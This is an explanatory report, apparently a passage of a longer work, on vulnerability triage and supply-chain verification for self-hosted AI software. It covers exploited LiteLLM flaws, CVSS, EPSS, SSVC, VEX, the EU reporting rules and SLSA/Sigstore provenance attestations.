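LiteLLM gives each client a key and looks it up in a PostgreSQL database when a request arrives. In versions from 1.81.16 until 1.83.7, the code inserted the submitted key directly into the text of the database query. An attacker could therefore send a "key" that ended the intended query early and added another. The attacker did not need a valid key, because LiteLLM ran the query to decide whether to let the client in.

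NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* lists GitHub's CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3 for this flaw. An attacker could read and perhaps change the database, which holds the keys that LiteLLM issues to its clients, the company's keys for commercial model providers, and settings that often include the master key. The developers fixed the flaw by passing the client's key to the database as a separate value, which the database never treats as part of the query.

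Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, describes the first attack that Sysdig recorded. The attacker went straight to the three tables that hold secrets and ignored those listing users and teams. When a query using a lower-case table name returned nothing, they repeated it with LiteLLM's unusual capitalisation. Clark infers that the attacker had read the database's published structure or had help from a language model. After about 20 minutes, the requests stopped, then resumed from a second address and ended with a crude query that tried to match any row. Clark interprets this last query as an automated tool reaching the end of its list.

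Sysdig saw no attempt to use a stolen key afterwards. Clark describes the activity as a fast and precise attempt but does not treat it as a confirmed break-in.

Stronger evidence comes from the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US agency CISA maintains. CISA (2026) adds a flaw when it has evidence that attackers are actively using it, and sets a date by which federal agencies must apply a fix or stop using the product. It usually does not publish that evidence. CISA added CVE-2026-42208 on 8 May 2026 and gave agencies until 11 May.

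That was 12 days after the first attack on Sysdig's decoy. The national database published its record of the flaw the same day, 8 May. A company relying on either source would have learned of the flaw almost two weeks late. Alerts based on GitHub's main database could have reached the company on 24 April, a day and a half before the attack.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-42271, was in a feature for connecting models to outside tools through MCP, the Model Context Protocol. Some tools run as a separate program on the gateway's machine, so their configuration contains the command that starts them. LiteLLM had two routes for testing a configuration before saving it, and both ran whatever command the request contained. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail*, the routes required a valid key but did not check its holder's permissions, so anyone with even the most limited key could run commands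 on the machine. The flaw affects versions from 1.74.2 until 1.83.7 and has a score of 8.7.

This flaw looked less urgent than the first because, on its own, it required a key. LiteLLM had also told users in an earlier notice about the same routes that nobody could exploit them without one. *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710*, from the security company Horizon3.ai, showed that an attacker could get around the key check by combining the flaw with another in Starlette, the web framework beneath LiteLLM. The attacker could send a false host name to bypass the check and then run commands. LiteLLM's developers wrote that the bypass works only in deployments that meet three specific conditions. They fixed the bypass in version 1.84.0, so a company that upgraded only to 1.83.7 had closed the command flaw but might still have had the bypass.

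CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its catalogue on 8 June, a month after the advisory, with a deadline of 22 June. Attackers used the flaw to install a cryptocurrency miner on Wiz's decoys. Their program returned the reply a real tool would have given, so the connection test seemed to succeed. It also deleted its files while the miner kept running in memory, so an administrator who checked only the test result and the disk would have seen little sign of the attack.

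Attackers have also broken into real systems. Microsoft (2026) describes three compromised AI installations, one of them a LiteLLM gateway. The intruders took secrets from the running program, collected data from its PostgreSQL database, installed a cryptocurrency miner and tried to keep their access. Microsoft thinks they probably got in by combining known flaws in the exposed gateway. Wiz reports that other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks combining CVE-2026-42271 with the Starlette flaw. CISA's entry, reproduced by GCVE (2026), still lists use by ransomware groups as unknown.

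CISA has since added flaws in more AI software to the catalogue. Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws* (2026) reports that CISA added CVE-2026-9198, a Langflow flaw with a score of 9.8, in August. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the batch added on 2 September included flaws in LiteLLM, Starlette and Kestra, which schedules automated tasks.

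The catalogue is incomplete, so a flaw's absence is only weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it. VulnCheck, which keeps its own list, added three more LiteLLM flaws on 26 November 2026, citing public reports of attacks. *3 flaws exploited* (Torres, 2026) found on 9 December that neither CISA's list nor the European Union's equivalent included them. VulnCheck may have been quicker than the two agencies, or it may accept weaker evidence.

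### How long servers stay unpatched

To measure patch delay, researchers would have to rescan the same servers after a fix came out and record when each one changed version. The LiteLLM and Chroma scans were each run only once, so they cannot be used to tell owners who patch within a week from owners who never patch. The other evidence covers only parts of the delay.

When Shifat and colleagues collected their advisories, about a fifth had no fix for operators to install. The share was highest for Go packages, at 10 of 22, though that group is small. Some developers will have released fixes since, so these figures do not show how long operators had to wait.

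Companies that get LiteLLM inside another product also depend on that product's maker to release a fix, which they then have to install. Red Hat learned of CVE-2026-42271 on 8 May 2026, the day the advisory became public, when a fixed version of LiteLLM already existed. GCVE's record lists fixed builds for three versions of Red Hat's OpenShift AI. Their build numbers appear to be timestamps. If so, the builds date from 16 to 24 June, 39 to 47 days after the advisory.

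Attackers evidently expect old versions to stay in use for much longer. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that runs honeypots, recorded 167 connections aimed at CVE-2026-42271 on 7 November, six months after the advisory. This is only indirect evidence of unpatched servers, because trying an old flaw takes an attacker almost no effort.

LiteLLM's developers release the most severe fixes privately first. They argue that a public patch can show attackers how a flaw works, and that AI agents make such patches easier to exploit. Wiz supports part of this reasoning. It has seen attackers use flaws in open-source AI software as soon as the fixes appeared in public code, often before a CVE existed. Releasing fixes privately helps organisations that use the private registry, as long as nobody leaks or studies the fix in the meantime. Everyone else unknowingly keeps running the vulnerable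 version, and a measurement of patch delay that starts from the public advisory will leave out that period.

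## Deciding which flaws to fix first

A scan of the support assistant could report dozens of flaws, many of them critical. Every upgrade takes time and may break something, so the company needs to decide which flaws to fix immediately and which can wait for the next planned release. Most teams start with the CVSS score, because nearly every advisory has one.

### Severity, forecasts and known attacks

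CVSS measures a flaw's severity, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit it against at least one target in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains both systems and recalculates EPSS scores daily. The EPSS model learns from attacks recorded by partners' sensors, and its inputs include the flaw's age and whether exploit code is public.

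FIRST compared CVSS and EPSS on about 139,000 CVEs, using scores from 1 October 2023 and attacks seen over the following 30 days. A company that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82% of the attacked flaws. But it would have had to fix more than half of the CVEs, and attackers used only about 4% of those. Fixing every flaw with an EPSS value of at least 10% would have covered 63% of the attacked flaws by fixing less than 3% of the CVEs, and attackers used about two-thirds of those. The comparison somewhat favours EPSS, because the model was trained on the same kind of sensor data that was used to judge the result. EPSS may also give values that are too low to flaws in software that few sensors monitor.

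EPSS values come with a percentile, which is easy to misread because a flaw can rank above most others and still be unlikely to be attacked. GCVE (2024) gives CVE-2024-50050, the pickle flaw in Meta's Llama Stack, a 0.87% chance of attack on 31 October 2026, which put it at the 59th percentile.

Known exploitation is stronger evidence than a forecast. Attackers have already used the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, whatever their scores. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CISA added CVE-2026-42271, the LiteLLM flaw that let users run commands, which scored 8.7. A company that dealt only with "Critical" flaws (9.0 or higher) would have put off fixing it while attackers were using it. However, CISA can list a flaw late, as it did with the other LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42208. Companies therefore have good reason to fix listed flaws sooner, but little reason to postpone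 others just because they aren't listed.

### Whether the flaw applies to this deployment

None of these measures considers how a company uses the software. A flaw is reachable if an attacker can get input to the vulnerable code in a particular deployment. This depends on the program, its settings and the network around it. Some tools trace which functions a program calls and drop warnings about code the program never uses. This is difficult in Python, because a program can choose a function by name while it runs, and the tool may miss that call.

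Settings can matter just as much. According to LiteLLM, the critical flaw CVE-2026-35030 let attackers bypass the login check only if the operator had turned on an optional login method. That method is off by default, so most operators could safely have given the flaw a low priority.

If an attacker cannot reach the vulnerable code, the flaw cannot do harm, and the company does not need statistics to show this. But the company may be wrong about whether the code can be reached, or its judgement may go out of date. For example, an engineer may turn on an optional feature a year later without remembering that the company dismissed an old warning because the feature was off.

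Suppliers can do part of this work for their customers through VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). A VEX statement names a product and a flaw and gives one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier that chooses "not affected" should add a reason, for example that the product does not contain the vulnerable code or never runs it. Scanners can read these statements and drop the corresponding warnings.

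MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the CVE record for the exploited database flaw, includes statements of this kind from Red Hat, which mark four of its packages as unaffected, including a chatbot for its automation platform. In the CVE Program's record for the vLLM video flaw, Red Hat marks its builds for NVIDIA and AMD processors as affected up to a certain build and its build for Google's TPU processors as unaffected. Four images of another Red Hat product have the status "unknown", so customers should not assume those images are unaffected.

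A supplier can also make the same claim in prose, though a scanner cannot use it in that form. After attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package in May 2026, LiteLLM told users that its gateway was not affected because it never imports that package.

A VEX statement is only as reliable as the supplier's analysis, and the supplier has a commercial reason to prefer "not affected". It covers the product as shipped, not a customer's own settings or additions. Scanners can also apply a statement too widely, as Trivy did when Rasheed and colleagues tested it on applications that used the vulnerable code directly.

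### CISA's decision tree

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces a single score with a series of questions. Carnegie Mellon University developed it, and CISA uses its own version, which asks:

- whether there is no known exploitation, a public demonstration of an attack, or active exploitation
- whether an attacker could automate the attack
- whether the attacker would gain partial or total control of the software
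- how much the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being depend on the software, rated low, medium or high

The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and "Track*" means also watching closely for changes. "Attend" means fixing it sooner and getting supervisors' attention. "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders.

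CISA publishes its answers to the first three questions in many CVE records, but each organisation must answer the fourth itself. Suppose a flaw is automatable, gives total control and affects software of medium importance. Without known exploitation, the decision is Track. A public demonstration changes it to Track*, and active exploitation changes it to Act.

The tree shows the reasons for a decision, which a severity score such as 9.8 does not. But its designers chose the branches by judgement rather than by fitting them to records of attacks, which is how FIRST builds EPSS. CISA's version also leaves out whether attackers can reach the system from the internet, which Carnegie Mellon's version for organisations that run software includes.

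### Three flaws in the support assistant

Suppose the company runs vLLM 0.14.0, Milvus 2.6.5 and LiteLLM 1.83.0. It lets business partners call the LiteLLM gateway over the internet, while Milvus's management port accepts connections only from inside the cluster. The vLLM server accepts images but has no video model. A scanner reports one critical flaw in each program.

| Flaw | Main published score | Score on CVSS 3.1 | Situation in the assistant | Order after triage |
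|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | 9.8 (version 3.1) | 9.8 | no video model | 3 |
| Milvus, CVE-2026-26190 | 9.8 (version 3.1) | 9.8 | port reachable only inside the cluster | 2 |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | 9.3 (version 4.0) | 9.8 | open to the internet, attackers already use it | 1 |

If the company sorts by the main published scores, the LiteLLM flaw comes last, partly because GitHub scored it with CVSS 4.0. That version uses a different method, so the flaw's 9.3 is not comparable with the other two scores. Red Hat scored the same flaw 9.8 with version 3.1. All three flaws tie on that version, so the company cannot use CVSS scores to rank them.

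When scoring the flaw, GitHub also assumed no harm to systems beyond LiteLLM, although the gateway's database holds the company's keys for commercial model providers. If GitHub had rated that harm as high, the score would have been 10.

The company should fix LiteLLM first because strangers can reach the gateway and attackers are already using the flaw. CISA rates the flaw as actively exploited, automatable and capable of giving an attacker total control. Those ratings lead to a decision of Act at medium importance, and Attend even at low importance. Upgrading isn't enough, since an intruder may already have copied the keys. LiteLLM recommends that operators whose gateway was reachable from an untrusted network review the history of database queries. The company should also replace the keys if it cannot rule out a theft.

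Milvus comes second. An attacker needs a foothold inside the cluster but could then take over the database without a password. The LiteLLM gateway could provide that foothold, because version 1.83.0 also has CVE-2026-42271, which lets an attacker run commands on the gateway's machine. Fixing LiteLLM first therefore makes an attack on Milvus less likely. The company can reduce the remaining risk the same day with a network rule that lets only the monitoring system reach the management port, and upgrade Milvus later that week.

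The vLLM flaw comes last because the takeover works only through a video model. The description in the CVE record omits this condition, so an engineer who read only that record would have no reason to rank the flaw lower. The condition appears in the longer advisory text, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) reproduces. CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 3 February 2026, the day after publication, so the company should check for newer reports before relying on that assessment.

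In the company's own VEX file, it is more accurate to mark the vLLM flaw "affected", with a low priority and a planned upgrade, than "not affected". The advisory calls servers without a video model "not affected", but that is true only of the takeover. The same CVE number also covers the leak of a memory address through image errors, and the assistant accepts images. A "not affected" statement would hide both problems, and the warning would stay hidden if someone later installed a video model.

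CISA's tree does not fully reproduce this order. At medium importance, the vLLM flaw gets Track, and the Milvus flaw gets Track or, if someone has published a working attack, Track*. The company ranks the two flaws using its knowledge of its own network and models. EPSS would not help much either, because it does not account for which model a particular server runs.

### One flaw with two scores

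The records used for these decisions contain errors. The Hacker News gives two scores for CVE-2024-50050, 6.3 and 9.3, without explaining who assigned them. Oligo's *CVE-2024-50050* attributes the 6.3 to Meta and the 9.3 to Snyk, a company that sells vulnerability scanners.

The first attribution conflicts with the CVE record, in which Meta's entry has no score and CISA added the 6.3 on 24 October 2024, the day after Meta published the flaw. The 9.3 uses CVSS 4.0, so it is fairer to compare CISA's 6.3 with Snyk's CVSS 3.1 score of 9.8.

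CISA's scorer assumed that the attacker needed a basic account and that the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability would each be low. Under the CVSS formula, these assumptions give an exploitability value of 2.84 and an impact of 3.37, and their sum of 6.21 rounds up to a score of 6.3. If all three losses were high, the score would be 8.8, and if the attacker also needed no account, it would be 9.8.

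The higher score fits the flaw better. Oligo found that the socket required no credentials, and an attacker who can run code on a server can usually read and change its data and shut the server down. In the same record, also on 24 October, CISA answered in its SSVC assessment that an attacker gains "total" control, which is hard to reconcile with low ratings for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A company that fixes every flaw scored 7 or higher would have fixed this one under Snyk's score but not under CISA's.

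### Two numbers for one flaw

CVE-2026-27893 and CVE-2026-4944 almost certainly describe the same vLLM flaw, in which two model files let remote model code run against the operator's wishes. GCVE (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) list the same two models and the same score, 8.8. The later record reports the flaw in version 0.14.1, which falls within the earlier record's range of affected versions.

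The dates suggest how this happened. Vulners, a vulnerability search service, lists a report of the flaw on the bug-bounty site Huntr with the date 20 February 2026. Huntr, which can issue CVE numbers itself, reserved CVE-2026-4944 on 26 March at 23:52 UTC. GitHub published CVE-2026-27893 less than five minutes later. Huntr published its own record two months later, on 28 May.

The duplicate inflates the count of vLLM's flaws and can also cause false warnings. GitHub's record lists 0.18.0 as the patched version, but Huntr's lists every version up to "latest" as affected, so a scanner that uses Huntr's range will keep warning a company that has already installed the patch. Huntr also classified the flaw as path traversal, although the description concerns a setting that the programmers had hard-coded to "true".

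Red Hat treated the second number as a separate flaw. On 8 July, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944 vllm* (2026) still listed it as "new" with no fixed version, although Red Hat had already released repaired builds for the first number. To find out whether it is safe, the support company should check that its vLLM version is 0.18.0 or later. It can also look in the two files to see whether the hard-coded setting is gone.

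### What the US database still analyses

For years, the US National Vulnerability Database gave companies a second opinion on a flaw's severity score and a standard list of affected products. NIST cut back this work in April 2026 and, according to SecurityWeek, now prioritises flaws that are in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, in software that federal agencies use, or in "critical software" as defined by a 2021 presidential order. It aims to add the details for flaws in the CISA catalogue within a day.

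NIST analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year before. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST moved its backlog of unanalysed CVEs from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It now reanalyses a record only when it learns of a significant change, and users can request analysis of a particular flaw by email.

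The criteria do not mention AI software. NIST will analyse a new flaw in vLLM or Milvus if attackers are already using it, or if the program counts as federal or critical software. Otherwise the company has to rely on whoever issued the CVE number. NIST analysed the first of the duplicate vLLM records, from March, but the second, NVD's *CVE-2026-4944 Detail* (2026), had no assessment on the day it was published in May and was listed as "Deferred" the next day. An analyst comparing the two might have noticed the wrong classification and the missing end of the version range.

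An expert quoted by Security Magazine expects the change to significantly affect tools built to rely on the database. A scanner that matches software only against NIST's product lists may miss a flaw that NIST has not analysed. Scanners that also use OSV or GitHub's advisories depend less on NIST, though GitHub's reviews have their own delays.

### Who gets the fix first

The company can start triage only once it knows about a flaw, and LiteLLM now tells some users before others. Its developers now assume that attacks begin after a release, rather than after an advisory as they used to, because anyone can have a model compare the new code with the old (LiteLLM, 2026).

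In October 2026 they tried releasing a fix privately before publishing it, for a critical flaw that let a stranger become an administrator of the gateway and, in some configurations, run code on its machine. On 6 October they put repaired versions in a private package registry and tried to notify every enterprise customer. They published the fix and the advisory on 27 October, a week later than planned, because it was hard to make sure each customer knew about the fix and had installed it. The release engineers also had to build and test everything twice, which took most of their time for three weeks.

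LiteLLM calls the pilot successful, but does not report how many customers upgraded before the announcement. The pilot also could not show how the policy affects users of the free version, because the flaw existed only in installations with an enterprise licence. LiteLLM has since opened a permanent registry, but in October it was still evaluating how to include open-source users.

Those users have good grounds to object. During the private period they run software its developers know is dangerous, and they cannot take even simple precautions, such as closing the gateway to the internet for a few weeks. People also start paying for early warning. Outsiders, who found several of vLLM's incomplete fixes, cannot check the repair before it is final.

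Secrecy may not last either, because a single careless or dishonest customer would be enough to end it. During the pilot, LiteLLM published new releases to the private and public registries in parallel. Python packages usually contain readable source code, so anyone with access to both registries could compare the packages and find the repair.

In LiteLLM's favour, an immediate public release would also put free users at risk, since many upgrade slowly. They would still have to upgrade before attackers exploited the flaw, only three weeks sooner. The private system leaves them worse off mainly if attackers learn of the flaw during those weeks, through a leak or by finding it themselves. AI weakens this argument, because models that can work out a flaw from a patch are also getting better at finding flaws without one.

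A shorter and more open arrangement would meet part of the objection. Linux distributions have long shared unpublished flaws on a private mailing list that limits secrecy to 14 days, and members do not pay the software's developers for access. The OpenSSL project announces the date of an important security release in advance, along with the highest severity of the flaws it fixes, but withholds the details. If LiteLLM gave similar notice, the support company could have an engineer ready on the day, even without an enterprise licence.

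### Reporting deadlines in the European Union

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The requirement applies to hardware and software sold in the EU, including products on the market before that date. Manufacturers report through a single platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

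| Deadline | Actively exploited flaw | Severe incident affecting the product's security |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | early warning | early warning |
| 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | details of the flaw, the attack and any countermeasures | first assessment of the incident |
| Final report | within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | within one month of the 72-hour report |

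The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. This limits private fixes, because a company with reliable evidence of an attack would struggle to justify telling only its paying customers. It can still keep a flaw secret while nobody is exploiting it.

The duty applies to flaws with evidence of active exploitation, whatever their severity score. Of the three flaws in the support assistant, only the LiteLLM one has such evidence. LiteLLM's developers sell an enterprise version, so the Act probably treats them as a manufacturer if they offer it in the EU. Organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use over the long term have a limited version of the duty, and people who publish free software outside any business have none.

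Whether the Act covers the support company depends on what it sells. If the assistant is part of a software product that the company supplies in the EU, the company may itself have to report an exploited flaw in the LiteLLM component within 24 hours. If the assistant is only a help page on its website, the Act probably does not cover it, although other EU rules on incidents may. Most of the Act's remaining requirements, including the duty to fix flaws without delay throughout a product's support period, apply from 11 December 2027.

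## What a provenance attestation states, and how often one is checked

When the support company ranks the flaws in vLLM 0.14.0, it assumes that the copy on its server is the one vLLM's developers released. A provenance attestation, a signed record of how a file was built, lets the company test that assumption. The test is of little use unless someone knows what the record should contain and checks the record against that.

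### The parts of an attestation

Most open-source projects can release their packages through a workflow, a scripted series of steps that a service such as GitHub Actions runs on a temporary machine. The workflow can produce an attestation for each file it builds. The core of the attestation is a short statement in a format called in-toto, which contains the file's name, its digest and what the build platform recorded about the build. A signed envelope encloses the statement, and a bundle adds the certificate and log entry that a user needs to check the signature. The example in GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) starts with the package's name and version, sigstore 1.2.0, and its SHA-512 digest.

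The SLSA specification recommends a format for the build details but does not require it. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* lists the repository, the commit (an identifier for one exact state of the code), the workflow and the date of the log entry among an attestation's contents. The table shows the parts of the attestation for one file of attrs, a widely used Python library. PyPI's default attestation is shorter than full SLSA provenance, and most of its information is in the certificate.

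| Part | Content for attrs-25.1.0-py3-none-any.whl | In PyPI's default attestation? |
|---|---|---|
| File | its name and SHA-256 digest | yes |
| Builder | the platform that ran the build, such as GitHub's own machines | yes, in the certificate |
| Source | the repository python-attrs/attrs and the commit | yes, in the certificate |
| Parameters | what the person or event starting the build could choose, such as the workflow file, the branch or tag, and options | workflow file and branch or tag only |
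| Inputs | the source code, plus build tools and packages if the platform records them | source commit only |

The inputs matter because two builds from the same commit can differ if they download different versions of a tool. Even full SLSA provenance may omit some of those tools.

npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, has two kinds of attestation. According to npm's *Generating provenance statements*, the provenance attestation comes from the build environment and links the package to its source, while the registry itself creates a publish attestation when an authorised user uploads a package. PyPI also uses the name "publish attestation", but for a statement that the project's own workflow signs.

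### A key that exists for minutes

With an ordinary signature, a developer has to guard a private key for years, and a thief who copies it can sign anything as the developer. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids this by giving each signature its own key.

The workflow first requests a token from GitHub that identifies the repository, workflow file and branch or tag being run. The token uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. The signing program then creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to the workflow's identity. The program signs the statement with the private key and then discards that key.

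Finally, the program records the signature in Rekor, a public log in which others can detect any alteration. The entry's timestamp shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, so users can still check the signature years later. A project can also search the log for signatures it doesn't recognise, though the log does not prevent misuse.

The identity in the certificate is quite specific. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists the identity for undici, a JavaScript library for web requests, as the repository nodejs/undici, the workflow file release.yml and the branch main.

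PyPI connects this identity to trusted publishing, in which a project registers a workflow and PyPI accepts uploads from it without a stored password. According to PyPI's technical documentation, the identity that signs an attestation must match the project's trusted publisher, so an attacker cannot build a fake version of attrs in their own repository and attach an attestation from there. But PyPI does not require attestations, so an attacker with a stolen upload token can upload a fake version without one.

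### What separates level 2 from level 3

SLSA's build track has three levels above zero. Each includes the requirements of the one below it.

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | the build platform generates provenance automatically, possibly unsigned | against mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| Build 2 | a hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | against changes to the file after the build |
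| Build 3 | builds cannot influence one another, and build steps cannot reach the signing secrets | against tampering during the build |

According to SLSA's *Build* page, anyone can forge provenance at level 1. At level 2, forgery takes a deliberate attack, though the attack may be easy. At level 3, an attacker would have to exploit a weakness in the platform, which is beyond the ability of most adversaries.

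Suppose a project tests code proposed by strangers in one workflow and builds its releases in another, and both workflows use the same cache of downloaded packages. A stranger's code could put an altered package into the cache during a test, and the release workflow would later build with it. The attestation would still correctly name the project's repository, workflow and commit, because the stranger would not have changed the repository. A level 3 platform has to keep each build's cache separate, even for builds of the same project.

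The other requirement protects the signing identity. If a program running in the build can read the workflow's OIDC token from the machine's memory, it can request a certificate from Fulcio and sign a file of its own. Discarding the private key after each signature does not prevent this, because the program can create a new one. Attackers exploited both weaknesses in May 2026.

SLSA's developers place npm's built-in provenance at level 2 in their analysis of that attack. Projects on GitHub can reach level 3 by calling a shared workflow written by someone else. Users of the package then have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow instead of each developer who can edit the project's build. A company cannot tell the level from a valid signature, so it has to find out separately what each build platform guarantees.

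A package's level also does not cover its dependencies. A level 3 attestation for vLLM would provide no evidence about the copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV, which contained half of the critical video flaw.

The build track starts from a commit and does not cover how that commit got into the repository. The SLSA specification cites SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, where a contractor with access to the repository added code that redirected money to themselves. An attestation for the resulting build would have been accurate. A second person reviewing the change might have caught it.

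Version 1.2 of SLSA therefore also has a source track. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 requires a preserved history and a record of how each revision came about, level 3 requires the project to enforce its technical rules continuously, and level 4 adds review by a second person. The revision records can include who made a change, whether the branch was protected against direct edits and whether the change met the review rules. Early drafts of SLSA combined source and build requirements in one series of four levels, and version 1.0 dropped the source requirements.

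### Checking an attestation

An engineer who has downloaded the attrs file and its attestation can check them in six steps:

1. **Signature.** Confirm that the signature matches the statement, that the certificate comes from Sigstore, and that the log entry falls within the certificate's lifetime.
2. **Digest.** Compute the SHA-256 digest of the downloaded file and compare it with the one in the statement.
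3. **Builder.** Compare the build platform with a list of platforms the company trusts, and note the level each one meets.
4. **Source.** Confirm that the repository is python-attrs/attrs, and not a copy under a similar name.
5. **Parameters.** Confirm that the project's release workflow ran, from a release tag or branch, without unexpected options.
6. **Policy.** Decide whether this is enough. The company may also want a minimum level, a source attestation or a vulnerability scan, and it needs a rule for files with no attestation.

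An attacker can pass the first two steps with a malicious package built in their own repository, because the signature is genuine and the digest is correct. Only comparing the attestation with the expected builder, source and parameters exposes the substitution. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* gives a command that checks the attrs file against an expected repository, which the engineer has to type in. The company decides which builder and parameters to expect.

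Under SLSA, each package registry or organisation defines what it expects. One simple method is to accept the identity on the first release a company installs and raise an alarm if a later release has a different one. Santos-Grueiro tested this on 165 packages from several registries, each with at least two releases signed through Sigstore. When the comparison used the full identity, 125 packages (75.8%) set off at least one alarm, largely because the identity includes the Git branch or tag, so a project that signs each release from a new tag gets a new identity every time.

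Ignoring branches and tags reduced the share to 13.9%, but it also discards useful information, since some projects maintain each older version on a separate branch. Santos-Grueiro suggests requiring the same repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and comparing branches only for projects that release from maintenance branches. With any tag accepted, 14.0% of the PyPI packages still set off an alarm, compared with 48.1% of the npm packages, which more often sign from branches.

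### What follows from a valid attestation

If all these comparisons succeed, the company has good evidence that this builder made this file from this source. This rules out several common attacks, because someone who steals an upload password, alters a file on a download server or publishes an imitation from another repository cannot produce the expected attestation. In the attack on Codecov, a company that measures how much of a program its tests cover, the attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file. According to the SLSA specification, provenance would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build.

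A provenance attestation does not show that the source code was benign. A developer can write malicious code and build it properly, and so can an intruder who gets a change accepted into the repository.

A provenance attestation also does not rule out a hijacked builder. The build platform records which repository and workflow it ran, and that record is still correct if hostile code runs inside the workflow and produces a result the developers never intended. Level 3 makes this harder, but it does not help if the workflow is set up to run a stranger's code with the release's permissions.

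Without attestations, a single stolen password is enough to publish a malicious package. If packages have attestations and users check them, the attacker has to get code into the repository or the build, which usually takes more work and leaves traces that others can investigate. Users also have to trust only a few build platforms instead of every person with permission to upload. These benefits depend on users checking, because an attacker can simply omit an attestation that nobody looks for. One could also object that attestations fail against attackers who can get code into the repository or the build, the ones a company should fear most, and may even lend their packages credibility. SLSA's developers concede part of this when they write that a "signed artifact is not necessarily a trustworthy one".

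The commit recorded in a package's provenance can differ from the one that produced the published file. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) found packages with this mismatch in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*. Some workflows start from one commit, change the version number, save this as a new commit and publish the result, while the provenance names the starting commit. An engineer who reviews the recorded commit would then be reading slightly different code from what was published. The mismatch was one of the rarer problems, accounting for 11 of the 185 causes the researchers identified for differences between rebuilt and published files.

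### Rebuilding the file

A company that doubts the builder can have someone else build the same source on separate machines. If hostile code entered only the original build, the two files would differ. Some independent rebuilders also publish their own packages, and a company that installs those avoids the original build. A rebuild does not help against malicious source code, which would be in both files.

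The comparison works only if untampered builds give the same result. Debian, a Linux distribution, builds packages on its own machines and records how it built them. It can reproduce more than 96% of them in its tests. On PyPI and npm, developers build packages wherever they like, and the registries keep no full record of the builds.

Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild the latest release of each of 34,005 packages automatically, using only public information. They counted a rebuild as a match if the files were identical, if only archive details such as timestamps differed, or if the only other differences were in documentation and other content that does not run. The table gives their results for packages without provenance. The last column is the product of the first two.

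| Registry | Rebuild completed | Match, among completed rebuilds | Match, among all packages tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |

These rates exclude packages that don't link to a public repository, so the shares for whole registries are probably lower. But someone who knew a project's build process could reproduce some packages that the automatic method could not.

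The most common cause of a mismatch was a different version of a build tool or dependency. Tidesurf's developers, for example, had built the package with Cython 3.2.3, which translates Python into C. Nothing in the source fixed that version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different C files. Other mismatches arose because the release workflow had edited the source or added files. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but weak evidence of tampering.

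Packages with provenance did better. On npm, 72.4% of rebuilds finished and 73.2% of those matched, so about 53% of all packages tried were matches. When the researchers ignored the provenance and rebuilt the same packages by guessing the commit, the share that matched fell by only 1.5 percentage points on npm and 3.6 on PyPI, and rose slightly on RubyGems. Projects that adopt attestations evidently tend to have orderly builds already. The attestation identifies the source reliably but omits much of what a rebuilder needs, especially the exact tool versions.

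Packages with compiled code were much harder to reproduce, because the result depends on the compiler and its settings. This is a problem for inference libraries, many of which contain compiled code for graphics processors.

Google runs a service called OSS Rebuild so that companies don't each have to rebuild packages themselves. In a comparison on 600 packages, it matched 158 and the researchers' own program matched 331. Both programs count some metadata differences as harmless, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the researchers ran both themselves and may have used Google's less skilfully.

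### Letting someone else do the checking

A product can have hundreds of dependencies, and few companies can check several kinds of attestation for each one. To reduce this work, SLSA defines a verification summary attestation. A verifier that the company trusts examines the build provenance and any other evidence, such as source attestations and scan results. The verifier then signs one statement of the outcome, and the company checks only that statement.

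Relying on a verifier's summaries saves a company a lot of work, but it also means adopting the verifier's policy. If the verifier accepts any valid signature without checking that the repository is the expected one, everyone who relies on its summaries may accept software built from the wrong repository.

### How many packages have attestations

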